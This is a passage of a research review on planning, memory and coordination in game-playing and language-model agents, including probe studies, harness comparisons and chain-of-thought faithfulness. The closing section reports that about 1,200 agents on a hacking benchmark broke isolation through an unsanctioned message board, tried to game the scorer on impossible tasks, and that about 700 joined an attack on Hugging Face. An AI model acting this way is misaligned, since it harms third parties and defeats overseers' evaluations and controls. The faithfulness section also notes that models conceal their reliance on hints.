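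The designers set some of the roles. Early agents tended to crowd into one part of the map, so the researchers assigned heroes to areas at random during training and penalised them for leaving, though a later comparison suggested that this had helped little. Handwritten rules controlled all item purchases, using a prediction of which heroes would end up poorest to decide who should buy equipment for the whole team. The clearest case of deliberation was also outside the players, in a separate program that chose the heroes before a game. It searched through the possible picks and replies, using the network's estimate of who would win with each line-up.

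"Coordination without communication" is only roughly true of OpenAI Five. The five copies of the network had no channel for sending messages, but an early stage of the network compared part of their processed inputs and passed on the largest value of each feature. If one feature had the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the shared result was 0.9. The inputs that differed between copies included each hero's previous action, so this link could in principle carry information about what a teammate had just done. Berner and colleagues did not test how much the team relied on it.

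### Reading future objectives from the players' memory

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in the copies' memories. They trained small networks to predict from a player's internal state which enemy buildings it would soon help to attack, where it would go, and whether it would soon kill or die. The target output for an event *T* steps away was *γ*ᵀ, where *γ* = 1 − 1/900. The system acts 7.5 times a second, so the target is about 0.78 for an attack 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away.

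In 1,000 self-play games, the predictions improved as the players trained. Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They plot recall and F1 scores without stating the values, so the accuracy can't be compared exactly with the Sokoban results. The time range is based on the earliest correct prediction of each objective, so it leaves out objectives that the probes missed and doesn't reflect false alarms.

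The same method also predicted which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy. The players had no plan to lose those buildings, so a probe can read a future event from a network that only predicts it. A player that judges fights well might likewise predict that its team will take a tower without having planned to take it.

Changes in the predictions are equally ambiguous. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they approached it, then fell when opponents chased them away. Predictions that reflected a plan should change this way when events contradict the plan, but a spectator's forecast would also rise and fall.

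Raiman and colleagues expected to find plans in the memory because they thought it was one of the few things that could keep a player's actions consistent over a long stretch of the game. The handwritten rule for covering landmarks is a simple counterexample, since it sticks to its target without any memory. Dota is far more complicated, and a player that keeps to an objective it can no longer see probably does need memory, but that memory might hold only facts about the map.

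Raiman and colleagues report no interventions or comparisons with probes that received only the raw observations. Bush and colleagues did both in Sokoban, because a network might not use information that a probe can read from it. The equivalent intervention in Dota would be to change a player's memory until the probe predicted an attack on a different tower, then see whether the player went there.

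### Later probes of partners

More recently, researchers have asked whether players represent their partners. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in the kitchen game Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. An extra action let the agent choose which of the two jobs its partner did.

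Agents with memory and varied training partners did better with new partners than agents without memory or agents trained with a single partner. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the new partner to the job it was faster at. The agent thus adapted to its partner within an episode, with the network's parameters frozen. The audit by Tessera and colleagues found no reliable benefit from memory in Overcooked, but it kept each team with its usual partners, so it did not test adaptation to new ones.

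Probes could read a partner's speed from the agent's memory, and they became more accurate as the episode went on. They were least accurate for agents that couldn't assign jobs. The title's claim that modelling emerges only when it matters is based on this result. But the probes also worked fairly well on agents that had trained with only one partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. A memory that tracks how often soup gets delivered will contain clues to a partner's speed, whether or not the agent uses them.

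Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the memory it built up in an earlier episode. This would be close to altering the agent's memory, which they did not do. If remembering a fast server led the agent to assign serving to a slow one at first, that would be good evidence that the stored information controls how it assigns jobs.

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes to read an opponent's strategy or secret card from a model's internal activity, and also asks the model to state the same information. Its subtitle refers to "broken links" between observations, beliefs and actions, so a model may hold an accurate belief about another player without acting on it.

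## A language-model agent with planning, reflection and tools

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. Its parameters stay fixed while people use it, and by itself it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness turns it into an agent by running a loop:

1. Put the instructions, the latest observation and any stored notes into the context.
2. Let the model write some reasoning and a command.
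3. Run the command in a game, a website or another program.
4. Add the result to the context and start again.

In the notation for trained policies, the model is the fixed function *f*, and the text that the harness carries forward is the memory *m*. A tool call is a command that the harness recognises, such as a search query. The model writes the query, and another program runs the search.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, made this cycle popular. They started from the set *A* of commands that an environment accepts and added the set *L* of all possible texts, so the agent could choose from *A* ∪ *L*. A text from *L*, which they call a thought, does nothing to the environment. It only makes the context longer:

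*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought)

A thought can therefore affect what the agent does only by influencing what the model writes next.

### One task, attempted twice

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example from ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It writes that it needs to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp, and lists places where a mug might be. It looks through the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the game lists both a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug and writes that it now needs to find a lamp. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the game replies that nothing happens. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one, tries twice to switch it on, and fails the task.

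That is the ReAct cycle of thought, command and observation. Reflexion adds an outer loop. After a failure, the harness asks the model to write down what went wrong, resets the game and adds this note to the context for the next attempt. Here the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

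Only part of that diagnosis was right. The order didn't matter, since the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. The useful part was the record of where the lamp was. The reflection also left out the agent's last mistake, claiming there was a lamp on desk 2. It still counts as reflection because the model assessed its earlier actions and changed its plan. But an agent can improve after reflecting even if its explanation of the failure is wrong.

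The model wrote the plan, the commands and the diagnosis. The harness ran the commands, stored up to three reflections and controlled when the model wrote one. In one version, a fixed rule triggered a reflection if an action had produced the same response more than three times in a row or the attempt had exceeded 30 actions. The harness also reset the house, which is rarely possible outside a game.

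On 134 ALFWorld tasks, Yao and colleagues' agent succeeded 71% of the time with thoughts and 45% without them. Both figures are for the best of six prompts. Shinn and colleagues' agent, which used reflection and repeated attempts, completed 130 of the 134 tasks. Without reflection, retrying stopped helping after the sixth or seventh attempt.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains to the close resemblance between the tasks and the worked examples in the prompt, rather than to the usual explanation, the mixing of reasoning with action. Resemblance alone can't explain the gap between 71% and 45%, because Yao and colleagues gave both agents the same examples and only removed the thoughts for the agent that scored 45%. But they had written those thoughts for the same types of task, so the model may have been copying a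 useful template.

Shinn and colleagues also tested reflection separately from checking. They had GPT-4 attempt 50 hard programming problems, with and without tests that the model wrote and the harness ran.

| Runs tests | Writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the table is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible. Without test results, the model couldn't tell whether its program worked and sometimes damaged a correct one. Whether reflection helps also depends on the model. The weaker starchat-beta solved 26% of a set of easier problems with or without it. Loops of this kind have since become common. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop", which repeatedly improves a program for one task using feedback, the defining theme of its 2025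 competition on abstract puzzles.

### The same model under two harnesses

A recent test gives a much larger example of what a harness contributes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

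| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. The Provider Adapter contains no solver and no information about the games. It mainly lets the model keep using what it has already worked out, so the comparison resembles the experiments that gave benchmark teams a memory and measured how much they improved.

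OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

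The model also affects the score. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9% is a result of the model and harness together, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as a property of the model.

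Astra's notes include short plans, such as an ordered list of three changes to make to a game's mechanisms. If the notes determine its later moves, Astra is planning in the ordinary sense. An experimenter could test this by editing a note in the middle of a game and seeing whether the moves change to match.

In a third set-up, Astra could run its own code, and it built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what it observed. Ordinary software then did much of the search for a route, as in STRIPS, except that Astra wrote the planner during the task. This is strong evidence of tool use as a means to an end, because the programs were specific to games that Astra had only just encountered.

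### Finding the way across a grid

High scores on such games don't show what a model represents while it plays. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task, with a smaller model whose internal activity they could examine, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid with walls to a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step it received the whole grid as text, wrote some reasoning and named one of four directions. The prompt contained only the instructions and the current grid, so the agent was a reactive policy with respect to its inputs, although it could reason at length before every move.

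The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes with only one route between any two squares. For each combination of size and wall density, Arghal and colleagues made ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. The researchers set the model to a low reasoning effort because otherwise it didn't finish its reasoning on large, dense grids.

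They then changed each grid without making it harder or easier, by reflecting it, rotating it a quarter turn, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. For accuracy, the *p*-values over 300 pairs of grids ranged from 0.18 to 0.84, and the effects were small. An agent with a habit such as "go right when unsure" should have done worse on the reflected grids.

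### A key that opens nothing

Three further grids tested how the agent handles a subgoal. In the first, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The prompt included the rule that the agent had to pick up the key before it could open the door, so the result shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but not that it worked out the need for a key by itself.

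The second grid had a key but no door. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In the third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time.

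The second grid is close to an outcome devaluation test, since removing the door makes the key worthless. The agent mostly passed, but sometimes acted as if the key still mattered. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The prompt could also be the cause, because it describes how keys work and stresses that the agent needs one to open a door. Running the same grid without that passage would help separate the two explanations.

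### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason and just after it finished. For each square, a small neural network predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Before reasoning, the network classified about 75% of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The probes usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but were less precise about walls. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%.

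The 75% accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the probe also received each square's coordinates and the edges of these grids are always walls (40 of the 121 squares on an 11-by-11 grid). A probe given only the coordinates would show how much of the accuracy comes from the layout that all the grids share.

The researchers next asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. The third column below gives the share of moves that were optimal on that map, and the last column gives the share of wrong moves that would have been right if the map were accurate.

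| Wall density | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open room) | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The agent's moves fit the true grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. The model can reread the grid while it reasons, so the map a probe finds beforehand may not closely match the information the model eventually uses.

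A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, against 25% for a random guess. The probe got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time before reasoning and less often after it, against about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for random guesses. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model holds a rough longer plan at first and then concentrates on the next step.

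Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes tend to continue in the same direction. Suppose a probe could predict only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and the agent repeated its last move 65% of the time. Repeating that prediction for all five moves would then be correct in 0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4% of cases. The longer-range results may therefore reflect no more than the agent's general direction.

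To test causality, the researchers copied activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 trials. Copying all the layers always changed it, whether at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is nearly the same as giving it a different grid, so these experiments, unlike the Sokoban ones, don't show that the decoded map or plan controls the moves.

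### Skill and pursuit

An agent that wanders in a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use the abilities it has towards a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

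All three results are averages. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and two blocks chosen at random reach 15 cm. One model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds a 16 cm tower, so it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another measures so poorly that 16 cm is the best it can do, so it scores 1 if it builds a 16 cm tower. Only the first model left some of its ability unused. MacDermott and colleagues' score, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, can be low either because a model lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has.

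To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For the tower task, they had a model estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the blocks' true heights, picked the two that seemed tallest and recorded the true height of a tower built from them.

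They used four tasks with three to five blocks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build the towers, while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appear.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

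Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and moved on without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design, which lowered its goal-directedness score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

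These models are now old, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for the harness to supply them. The distinction is still useful, but it counts any missing ability that the separate tests don't measure as a lack of pursuit, and keeping several steps in mind at once may be such an ability. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, and that longer contexts did not explain the gap. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its separate skills predicted. Either encouragement is a weak way to change what a model pursues, or part of the shortfall is a missing skill.

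### When written reasoning counts as deliberation

Gemini's unheeded remark about measuring again raises a wider problem. A model that writes out several options and chooses one appears to deliberate, but it may have settled on its answer earlier, or for reasons it never wrote down. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint added to the question, while its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

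Such results show that the reasoning text leaves things out, but the answer could still depend partly on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore separates completeness (the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer) from necessity (altering the reasoning changes the answer). Necessity matters more for deliberation, because a person can work through a decision carefully without mentioning, or even knowing, everything that swayed them.

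Suppose a model writes that four boxes of six eggs make 24, and that 19 remain after five break. An experimenter changes 24 to 26 and lets the model continue from there. If it answers 21, it was using the written total. If it answers 19, it either ignored the total or corrected the error. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this idea to agents by replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one and running the agent again from that point. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a task and calculates what the answer should become. It also includes a control edit that keeps the meaning and so should not change the answer.

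How much the written reasoning affects the answer seems to depend on the task and on the part of the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning and concludes that task difficulty influences whether the reasoning affects the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds a point in the reasoning after which further steps have little effect on the final answer, so a model can keep writing as if it were still deciding. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a study in which reasoning models did better than others, although the study used only one kind of hint. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) warns that behaviour alone can be misleading, and intervenes on the model's layers to test whether the reasoning contributes to the answer.

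There is good evidence that written or stored reasoning often affects what agents do. Planting sentences in the pricing agents' plans changed their prices slightly, and discarding the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra made them perform much worse. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the next move was much easier to read from the model's activity after reasoning than before, which suggests that the move was often not yet determined when the model began to write.

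Written reasoning counts as deliberation only if it compares courses of action by their consequences and changing that comparison changes the choice. The agent with the mug wrote a plan but never compared different courses of action. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers test whether reasoning text represents the model's decision process before they use it as evidence.

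### Planning without written steps

A model can also plan without writing anything down. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models chose later parts of their output before producing the words in between, as a poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line. Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none is not clear evidence of this kind of planning, because the model could still write notes in its visible output. Such notes might also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning under the Standard harness, which kept notes and discarded hidden reasoning.

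Everitt and colleagues report that most benchmark studies up to 2024 concluded that language models lacked essential planning abilities. Those conclusions are out of date for the best current systems. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. Under the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, well below Sol and Astra. The games also test exploration and rule-finding, so the scores don't measure planning alone. ARC Prize notes that the games, with their fixed rules and clear endings, are far simpler than the real world.

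An agent may also plan in one setting but not in another. When Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, both backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. They focused on their current position and rarely reasoned about earlier moves.

### Goals that arrive as words

A language-model agent responds to a new goal immediately. Everitt and colleagues asked for the tallest tower in one task and two equal towers in another, and the models pursued a different arrangement for each without retraining. The simulated mouse with a goal label could do this too, but a lookup table is a much less plausible explanation for the language model's behavior, because people can give it goals that nobody listed during training.

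Words can also lower a goal's value. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in bothering, it built worse towers. This resembles outcome devaluation, except that the rats learned from experience that the food was bad, while the model was only given an instruction and may have just acted as if it valued the goal less.

Unlike Kamthan's drones, the agents in these experiments choose the means to a goal. They break a task into parts, fetch a key to open a door or write a program to search a maze. The user or experimenter still sets the overall goal. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to an exception because the player has to discover what counts as winning, but the player is still working out the game's goal rather than choosing its own.

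Training can add goals that the user never mentioned. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring every block many times. A model that stops measuring for that reason is pursuing a goal that isn't in its prompt, but its developers gave it that goal too, perhaps without intending it to apply to measuring blocks.

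## Groups of language-model agents, with and without a message channel

Language-model agents can work together without exchanging messages, as the landmark-covering agents do, or by writing to one another. Groups without messages are more like the trained teams, because their members have to coordinate their choices without agreeing on them. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied such groups using a guessing game that players lose if they all reason in the same way.

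Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents there are.

Suppose the target is 137 and every agent keeps halving the range that remains. All ten first guess 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then try 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The total is 130 when they all guess 13 and 140 when they all guess 14, so the group can't reach 137 while every agent guesses the same number. The agents have to split, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13. The two robots choosing between charging bays had the same difficulty.

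Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told each agent, as a secondary approach, to consider what the others might guess and complement them.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three versions. Riedl then repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per version.

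| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona, and think about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

All four models did better with personas than without, but three of them did worse when the instruction to think about the other agents was added. The smaller differences could be due to chance. Personas probably help by giving each copy of the model a different input, as the hero labels did for the Dota network. Riedl found no sign that a group's particular personas mattered.

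A group may also win largely by chance. Suppose the ten agents have narrowed the choice to 13 or 14, and each then tosses a coin in every round to pick one. The chance that exactly seven pick 14 is 120/1,024, or about 12%, so the group would hit 137 within ten rounds about 71% of the time. (A target of 131 is much harder, at about 1% per round, because exactly one agent has to pick 14.) Riedl compared the language models with simulated agents that halve the range without randomness, and groups of those usually fail. Simulated agents that choose at random between the last two numbers would be a better control, because GPT-4.1's answers also varied at random at the setting Riedl used.

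### Information that only the group carries

Riedl's main question was whether a group's guesses contain information that no single member's guesses contain. A game with two agents shows what this means. Each guesses 10 or 20 with equal chance, and the target is 30. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the guesses and *Y* is whether the total is right, then

I(*X*₁; *Y*) = 0, I(*X*₂; *Y*) = 0, I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

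One guess doesn't show whether the agents succeeded, because the other agent is equally likely to match it or not, but the two guesses together do. Information that is available only from both guesses together is called synergy. If the agents always made the same guess, either one would show whether the total was 20 or 40, and the information would be redundant.

The agents in this example could be two coins, so synergy alone does not show that agents are thinking. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition, and notes that it arises in much simpler systems.

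The main measure looks one round ahead. It takes the current guesses of two agents, works out how much they reveal about the pair's next guesses, and splits the result into four parts:

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *X*₁′, *X*₂′) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

Riedl compared each group's synergy with the synergy in a shuffled copy of the same data. About 32% of the GPT-4.1 groups passed this test, which 5% should pass by chance. The share was 37% with plain instructions, 44% with personas, and 18% when agents with personas were also told to think about one another.

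However, this split can show synergy between agents that ignore each other. Suppose each agent tends to repeat its own last guess, high or low, whatever the other does. If each agent's current guess gives an amount *a* of information about its own next guess, the two current guesses together give 2*a* about the pair's next guesses. Riedl's method counts *a* of this as redundancy and *a* as synergy. Shuffling the rounds disrupts each agent's habit as well as any link between the agents, so comparing the results with shuffled data doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

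Riedl's many further checks gave mixed results. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of the simulated range-halvers, only the groups told to think about the others showed synergy (*p* = 0.025). With a simpler correction for trends over time, all the groups except those showed it (*p* = 0.99 for the exception). A second measure tests whether the group's total error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions does. Only about 3.5% of single groups passed that test at the 5% level, although the pooled results were significant.

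The instruction to think about others changed how the groups behaved. The groups that received it were the only ones in which three agents' combined guesses predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled data did. The third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, which Riedl takes as a sign that the agents aligned with a shared signal. Agents in these groups also differed from one another more consistently. But the prompt had suggested that some agents might be guessing higher or lower and had asked each agent to complement the group, so the agents may have been following a hint rather than discovering roles themselves.

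The agents' written reasoning does mention the other players. One agent predicted that somebody might guess 4 or 5 and somebody else 7 or 8, then stuck with 6 as the most efficient choice. It may well have chosen 6 without the prediction. Qwen3 often got stuck in its reasoning. When the feedback seemed contradictory, it wrote that the other players might have changed their guesses, noted that it couldn't know, and started again. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once. In this game, an agent can correctly recognise that its partners are changing their guesses without being any better able to choose its own.

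### Language models in games built for trained teams

Trained networks have established results in Overcooked and Hanabi, but not in the guessing game. *LLM-Coordination* (2023) tests language-model agents in both Overcooked and Hanabi. Its agents alternate between thought and action, as in ReAct. They also use self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer, and self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Any score comparison is therefore between a language model with a harness and a trained network that outputs its next move directly.

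Playing with unfamiliar partners is the more revealing test, but it is harder to set up with language models. Two copies of one model have had identical training, so they resemble Hanabi partners from the same training run, whose scores can fall sharply with partners from another run. Models from different developers would be less familiar partners, but both were probably trained on some of the same advice about Hanabi hints, so they may already share conventions. A better test would teach one player an invented convention and see whether its partner picks it up during the game.

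### Matching answers without talking

People can often choose the same thing without talking. When strangers try to pick the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100, although two random choices would match only one time in a hundred. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 20 language models find them too.

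They used multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions in each city. To measure agreement, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose option *j*, this is

*C* = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten players face four options. Seven choose the first, and the other three each choose a different one of the remaining options. Then *C* = (7 × 6) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.47, compared with 0.25 for random choices. Multiplying *C* by the number of options gives a score of 1.87, compared with 1 for random choices.

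The original experiment had three versions, which provide a useful control. Some people only had to pick an answer, some had to guess what another person would pick, and some had to coordinate with another person. When told only to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their lead narrowed when they had to guess or coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions.

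So the models often give matching answers even when nobody has asked them to match. This suggests shared habits more than reasoning about a partner, and other results in the paper fit that explanation:

- Models from the same family matched much more often than a mixed group.
- Setting two open models from OpenAI to reason for longer didn't improve matching, and sometimes made it worse.
- The larger of the two often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the list.

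Choosing the first option works only if the partner sees the options in the same order. Each of Matiisen and colleagues' landmark-covering agents had learned a similar habit of favouring a particular position in its list of inputs. The language model's long justification makes the habit harder to spot.

When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models' matching improved a lot, to human level or better. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The models evidently had the cultural knowledge they needed but didn't use it reliably until prompted to.

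Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which matching is only part of the aim. Two players see a board with disks, and each secretly assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. The researchers paired the models' choices with choices students made in an earlier study.

| Model | Average payoff for the model | Average payoff for the student |
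|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model caused fewer disputes and left its partner much better off. Its results were close to those of a handwritten program that gives each disk to the nearest player. A player can therefore get a high score in this game without reasoning about the other player's thoughts, though the similar results don't show that the model follows the program's rule.

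An experimenter could distinguish reasoning about a partner from the effects of shared training by changing the description of the partner while keeping the options the same. If the experimenter tells the model that its partner sees the list in a different order, the model should stop relying on the first position. If the partner is described as having grown up in another country, the model should choose the option that would stand out to someone from there. Repeating the questions with invented names and symbols would make familiar examples less helpful. A model that adjusted correctly across many such changes would be using information about its partner, although it might have learned to do so from similar puzzles.

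### About 1,200 agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

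Judging by the messages, many agents were almost certainly working on the same problem. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks discussed how to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. METR concludes that the attack grew out of this effort and seemed mainly intended to learn how the scorer worked.

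The best evidence that the agents' written beliefs mattered is that they acted on a false one. Within hours, the agents on the board could produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. They spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answers in case this disqualified them. It would be hard to explain from their actions alone why agents with the right answers kept working, but their text makes the reason clear.

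The division of work is also much easier to see on the message board than in a silent team. Each assignment was a message to a named agent, and investigators could check whether that agent then did the job. An observer of the landmark-covering agents can see where each one goes, but has to infer whether anything inside them corresponds to an assignment.

One agent became a major coordinator after receiving notes from another agent that had the same task but less budget left. It wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though their coordination sometimes broke down into conflicts.

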